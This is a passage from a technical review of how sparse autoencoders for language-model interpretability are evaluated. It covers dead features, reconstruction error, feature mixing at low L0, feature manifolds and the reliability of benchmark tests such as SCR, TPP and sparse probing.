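The method's main weakness is that it is sensitive to outliers, because the envelope depends only on the best results. If a coding error gave one Top-K run an EV of 0.99, that run would define the envelope at every larger $u$, and all the other families would appear to have worse technology. Economists' models for the individual frontiers usually include a noise term, but an envelope drawn directly through the best SAEs has none. Using the mean of each arm instead of its best seed reduces the problem. Another option is to repeatedly draw, say, ten runs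 at random and average the best result from each draw, so that no single result dominates. This would also make families with different numbers of runs easier to compare.

### Existing SAEs that could serve

Few published collections record both liveness and reconstruction for several families on the same network. The table lists three that come close and, for comparison, a recent public suite.

| Collection | Families | L0 | Seeds | Liveness |
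|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Li | Top-K with and without an L2 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU | 256 to 270 | Up to 13 | Near-dead at two thresholds, only for Top-K |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | L1, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU, Matching Pursuit | 15 to 45, matched | 5 | Features silent on a million samples, plotted but not tabulated |
| Xu and colleagues | L1, Top-K, JumpReLU | 51 to 226 | 1 | Share of features that fired in 256,000 training tokens |
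| He and colleagues | JumpReLU | 80 and 160 (targets) | – | None reported |

Baker and Li's experiment may need only one more measurement to be a useful test. Without noise, their BatchTopK SAE has an FVE of 0.951 and their JumpReLU SAE 0.921, compared with 0.900 for plain Top-K. All three share the network, the dictionary size and almost the same L0, but the paper doesn't give near-dead fractions for BatchTopK or JumpReLU. If BatchTopK has no more near-dead features than plain Top-K, it dominates plain Top-K, which then can't be on a common frontier. If BatchTopK has many more, a single frontier remains possible. Their code is public, so anyone could measure the missing fractions.

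Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark best fits the first steps of the protocol, since its SAEs have the same L0, dictionary size and number of training samples. Of the five families, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance and never had dead features, so there is no trade-off across families between reconstruction quality and strictly dead features in this benchmark. Testing for a trade-off with near-dead features would require the firing rate of each feature.

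The benchmark also takes little compute. One SAE trains in 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so five families with ten configurations each and five seeds per configuration would take about 60 to 80 hours. A negative result would not settle whether real language models behave the same way, because the benchmark builds its synthetic activations by summing fixed directions.

One of their experiments also shows why each family needs its own tuning. In a Matryoshka SAE, the usual auxiliary loss trains all dead features on what the full dictionary fails to reconstruct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested part of the dictionary its own auxiliary loss, based on that part's larger error. This reduced the number of dead features, especially at low L0. If a comparison had used the standard loss for every family, the Matryoshka design would have appeared to cause dead features that a better-suited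 loss prevents.

Xu and colleagues provide the most complete tables. Their 150 SAEs cover three families, five layers in each of the two generators, and five ways of preparing the input. The table below compares SAEs whose bias started at the mean with otherwise similar ones whose bias started at zero, with one pair for each of the ten layers.

| Family | Fewer dead features | Higher EV | Lower EV |
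|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 10 of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| L1 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 |

With Top-K, centering raised EV by at most 0.0022, but it cut the dead fraction by up to 45 percentage points at exactly the same L0. With JumpReLU, L0 changed too, but in four of the ten pairs both measures improved while L0 fell, so a higher L0 can't explain those improvements. With L1, EV fell in nine pairs. L0 also fell in seven of them, which could explain the loss. In the other two, L0 rose, so centering probably did involve a real trade-off there.

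The comparison between families changes when L0 is matched. On six of the ten layers, some JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 94 to 226, compared with 64 for Top-K, have a higher EV than any Top-K SAE but many more dead features, which suggests a trade-off. Excluding SAEs with LayerNorm inputs, whose EV is on a different scale, 20 L1 and JumpReLU SAEs ended within 10% of Top-K's L0. A centred Top-K SAE on the same layer dominates 18 of them. The other two are L1 SAEs at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, which use about 10% of their features, compared with 7% for Top-K, but have an EV of 0.98, compared with 0.9997.

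This doesn't prove that Top-K has a better frontier. Only the Top-K SAEs were trained with AuxK, and all three families used the same learning rate. Xu and colleagues used short runs to tune the sparsity settings for L1 and JumpReLU, choosing the settings with the lowest error among those that gave an L0 between 64 and 100. L0 often moved further during full training. The saved checkpoint is the one with the lowest validation error, so the SAEs may also have had different amounts of training when their dead features were counted.

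Pooling results across layers would also be misleading. On each layer, centering increased the share of features in use without lowering EV. But across the ten Top-K SAEs that started at the mean, the rank correlation between EV and that share is −0.95, because later layers are harder to reconstruct and use more of the dictionary.

EV values from different layers aren't comparable in any case. Xu and colleagues calculate variance over all tokens and dimensions together, so differences between the average values of the dimensions count as variance to explain. If these averages are centred on zero, an SAE that only ever predicted the mean activation would have an EV of about

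$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is outlier severity. At $\gamma = 8$ this is already 0.985, while FVE would be zero. Comparisons on the same layer avoid the problem because the total variance is the same.

SAEBench (2025), a benchmark for SAEs trained on language models, could provide a more realistic test than synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduce some of its results for SAEs with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which already share a network, a layer and a dictionary size. They consider its task scores too noisy to separate designs that differ only slightly. Noise may matter less for this test because it would compare FVE, which hardly varied between seeds in Baker and Li's experiments. A researcher would run all the SAEs on the same text, count how often each feature fires and compare SAEs with a similar L0.

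The large public suites are less suitable, because each mostly covers one family of autoencoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU on Google's Gemma models, while Llama Scope uses Top-K on Llama 3.1 8B, so using them to compare JumpReLU with Top-K would also compare two different language models. The closest match is between Qwen-Scope, which uses Top-K, and the paper's own suite, which uses JumpReLU on models from the same Qwen3 family. But Qwen-Scope covers the base models and the paper's suite covers the instruction-tuned ones, and the two suites also differ in training data and dictionary sizes.

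## Whether either measure identifies a good dictionary

The SAEs with the fewest dead features and the best reconstruction don't always have the best features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance and never had dead features, but they recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, despite poor reconstruction and many dead features at the lowest L0.

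The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), one score for recovery, pairs SAE features with true features to match their directions as closely as possible, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities. An F1 score measures how well each SAE feature's firing predicts the firing of the true feature it matches best.

The true directions overlap slightly, so the remainder that Matching Pursuit fits at each step can line up by chance with a feature whose concept is absent. Using that feature still lowers the error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but scored lower on both MCC and F1, while the other designs explained less variance.

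### How mixing features lowers the error

An L0 that is too low creates a similar conflict in ordinary SAEs. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 50 true features at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 active at once. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with exactly the true directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, even though its features were mixtures of several true ones.

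The paper's proof for two features makes the reason easier to see. Suppose true features A and B have directions at right angles and activations of size 1. A fires alone on 20% of tokens and with B on another 10%. The SAE has two features but can use only one per token.

With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one of the two true features whenever both fire, so the average squared error is 0.1. Now tilt the SAE's feature for A towards B by an angle $\theta$. The error on tokens with A alone rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$, while the error on tokens with both falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average becomes

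$$0.2 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A small tilt adds error in proportion to $\theta^2$ but removes error in proportion to $\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the total error. The best angle is 22.5°, which lowers the error by 41%, to 0.059, but makes one of the SAE's features wrong.

Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller experiment with five true features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. The latent for each true feature gained positive components of features that often fired with it, or negative components of features that rarely did. When the true features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

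In the larger experiment, training recovered the true features when L0 matched the true value of 11. At an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures again, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected all of them.

Comparing SAEs at the same L0 doesn't solve this problem if that L0 is too low for all of them, because the SAE with the lowest error may be the one that mixes features most. Reconstruction error can't be used to find the right L0 either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of features, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy model. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and features were best at recognising labelled concepts near that point. The measure is better for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best one, because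 some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chaudhry and colleagues used L0 targets of 32 to 128 in their comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, so mixing could explain part of Top-K's higher FVE there. But nobody knows the right L0 for that network, and the AEN-SAE had much the same L0 limit.

The right L0 doesn't guarantee good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some true features were much more common than others, all four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Matryoshka SAEs did best in one synthetic test and were among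 the worst in the other, so the ranking of designs depends on how researchers generate the data, even when the true features are known.

### Live features that describe the same thing

Dead features are wasted, but live ones can also be largely redundant. The usable atom fraction excludes near-identical features, but several features can split a single concept without being similar enough to be excluded.

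This can happen when a concept is a feature manifold, a curved set of points instead of a single direction. Suppose a network arranged the days of the week on a circle, and an SAE could activate only one feature for each point. With evenly spaced directions and the best possible activations, four features would leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight would leave 5%, and 24 would leave 0.6%, with all 24 live. Neighbouring directions among the 24 would have a cosine similarity of 0.97, which most cut-offs would count as duplication, compared with only 0.71 among the eight.

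Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, until they had dozens. An SAE might therefore reduce its loss more by dividing a common manifold into finer pieces than by learning a rare concept.

Their model treats training as a problem of allocating features. True feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ features. If the loss on each true feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the total is

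$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the optimum, one more feature would lower the total equally wherever the SAE added it. This makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, this falls so steeply that the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. The number of different true features the SAE finds then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many true features.

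A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's dictionary, and a count of dead features wouldn't reveal it. In a simulation where only the most common true feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million true ones. About 97% of its features described the manifold.

It isn't clear whether real SAEs behave this way, because Michaud and colleagues don't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for real networks. When the points on their toy manifolds also varied in distance from the origin, the loss levelled off early, so adding more features to the same manifold would reduce the loss very little. The model also assumes that different true features are at right angles and that each SAE feature responds to only one of them.

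### How live features affect benchmark scores

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers judge SAEs by tests such as those in SAEBench. Two of these tests switch off a few SAE features and measure the effect on a classifier:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
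- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.

An SAE can score higher on both measures simply because it has fewer live features, which makes it easier to remove one concept without affecting others. The variational SAE had only 1,474 live features, so Baker and Li kept only the 1,474 most used features of its Top-K baseline before scoring both SAEs on distinguishing professors from nurses.

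| Test | Variational SAE | Top-K, 1,474 features | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.1017 | 0.0201 | +0.082 | +0.024 to +0.150 |
| TPP | 0.1055 | 0.1905 | −0.085 | −0.090 to −0.081 |

The variational SAE is better according to SCR and worse according to TPP. Cutting down the baseline doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement, because a Top-K SAE trained from scratch with 1,474 features gave almost the same comparison on this task. Baker and Li also checked whether the two tests selected features with different firing rates, and found that they did not. The intervals reflect only the choice of test examples, and the comparison covers one pair of trained SAEs, so it is weak evidence about variational SAEs in general. Still, a researcher who reported only one of the tests could have confidently concluded that the variational SAE was better or that it was worse, depending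 on the test.

Neither test is reliable enough to settle the question. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark (five designs at seven L0 values) and adapted the SAEBench tests to it. The table shows Spearman's correlation between each test score and MCC. The number of features is how many the test switches off or, for sparse probing, how many a classifier may use to recognise a concept.

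| Test | Number of features | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| Sparse probing | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.55 / +0.65 / +0.82 |

Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP. At the standard setting of 10 features, SCR looks much better than TPP, but it gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with MCC at that setting also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the tests switched off 500 features, as if training made the SAEs worse.

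Sparse probing did better, although nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on simple concepts, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even it had trouble separating close variants of one design. Of 34 measures, only seven reliably distinguished four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Mean squared error was the steadiest measure, which helps explain why researchers rely on it even though a lower error can come from worse features.

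Korznikov and colleagues give another reason for caution about sparse probing. They trained SAEs on language models while keeping parts of the SAEs fixed at, or close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.72 and 85% for fully trained ones. But the features in one of these baselines could still learn a good deal. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, which in theory lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start.

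### When all three improve

Dead features and reconstruction error can still be useful guides, because improvements in both at the same sparsity have sometimes come with better features. This happened when Simon and colleagues centered their synthetic activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used separate auxiliary losses to reduce dead features in Matryoshka SAEs, and these losses also helped the SAEs recover the true features.

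Both changes removed an obstacle to training. Matching Pursuit instead gives the encoder more freedom to fit the data, and a very low L0 pushes each feature to stand in for several. That may be why better reconstruction came with better features in one case and worse features in the others, but these few examples can't establish a general rule.

### Choosing between SAEs

Researchers should choose L0 first, judging it by the similarity between features and by sparse probing instead of by reconstruction error. When two SAEs of the same design have a suitable L0 and one is clearly better on both measures, it is probably the better choice. When the designs differ, doing worse on both measures is a weaker reason to reject an SAE. If researchers had kept only the SAEs in the synthetic benchmark that no other SAE beat on both measures, they could have rejected the Matryoshka SAEs, which had the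 best features.

If one SAE has fewer dead features but another reconstructs better, the two measures can't show which has better features. This applies to Baker and Li's plain Top-K SAE and their version with an L2 penalty, and they didn't test either on labelled concepts. Even SAEs that are nearly equal on both measures can differ substantially in how well they recognise labelled concepts. Two such SAEs in *Size Doesn't Matter*, one with a cosine encoder and one with a standard encoder, differed by 14.6 points in accuracy. This gap is unlikely to be due to noise in the test alone, since Chanin found that 3.5 points was enough to exceed the noise in a similar test on another SAE.

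The most useful comparison is therefore sparse probing on many datasets, with several training seeds for each SAE and concepts close to those the user cares about. Someone looking for rare medical findings needs features for them, even if those features fire too rarely to affect FVE. If the user plans to replace a model's activations with the SAE's output, reconstruction itself matters, and the fraction of loss recovered is a more direct test than the number of live features.
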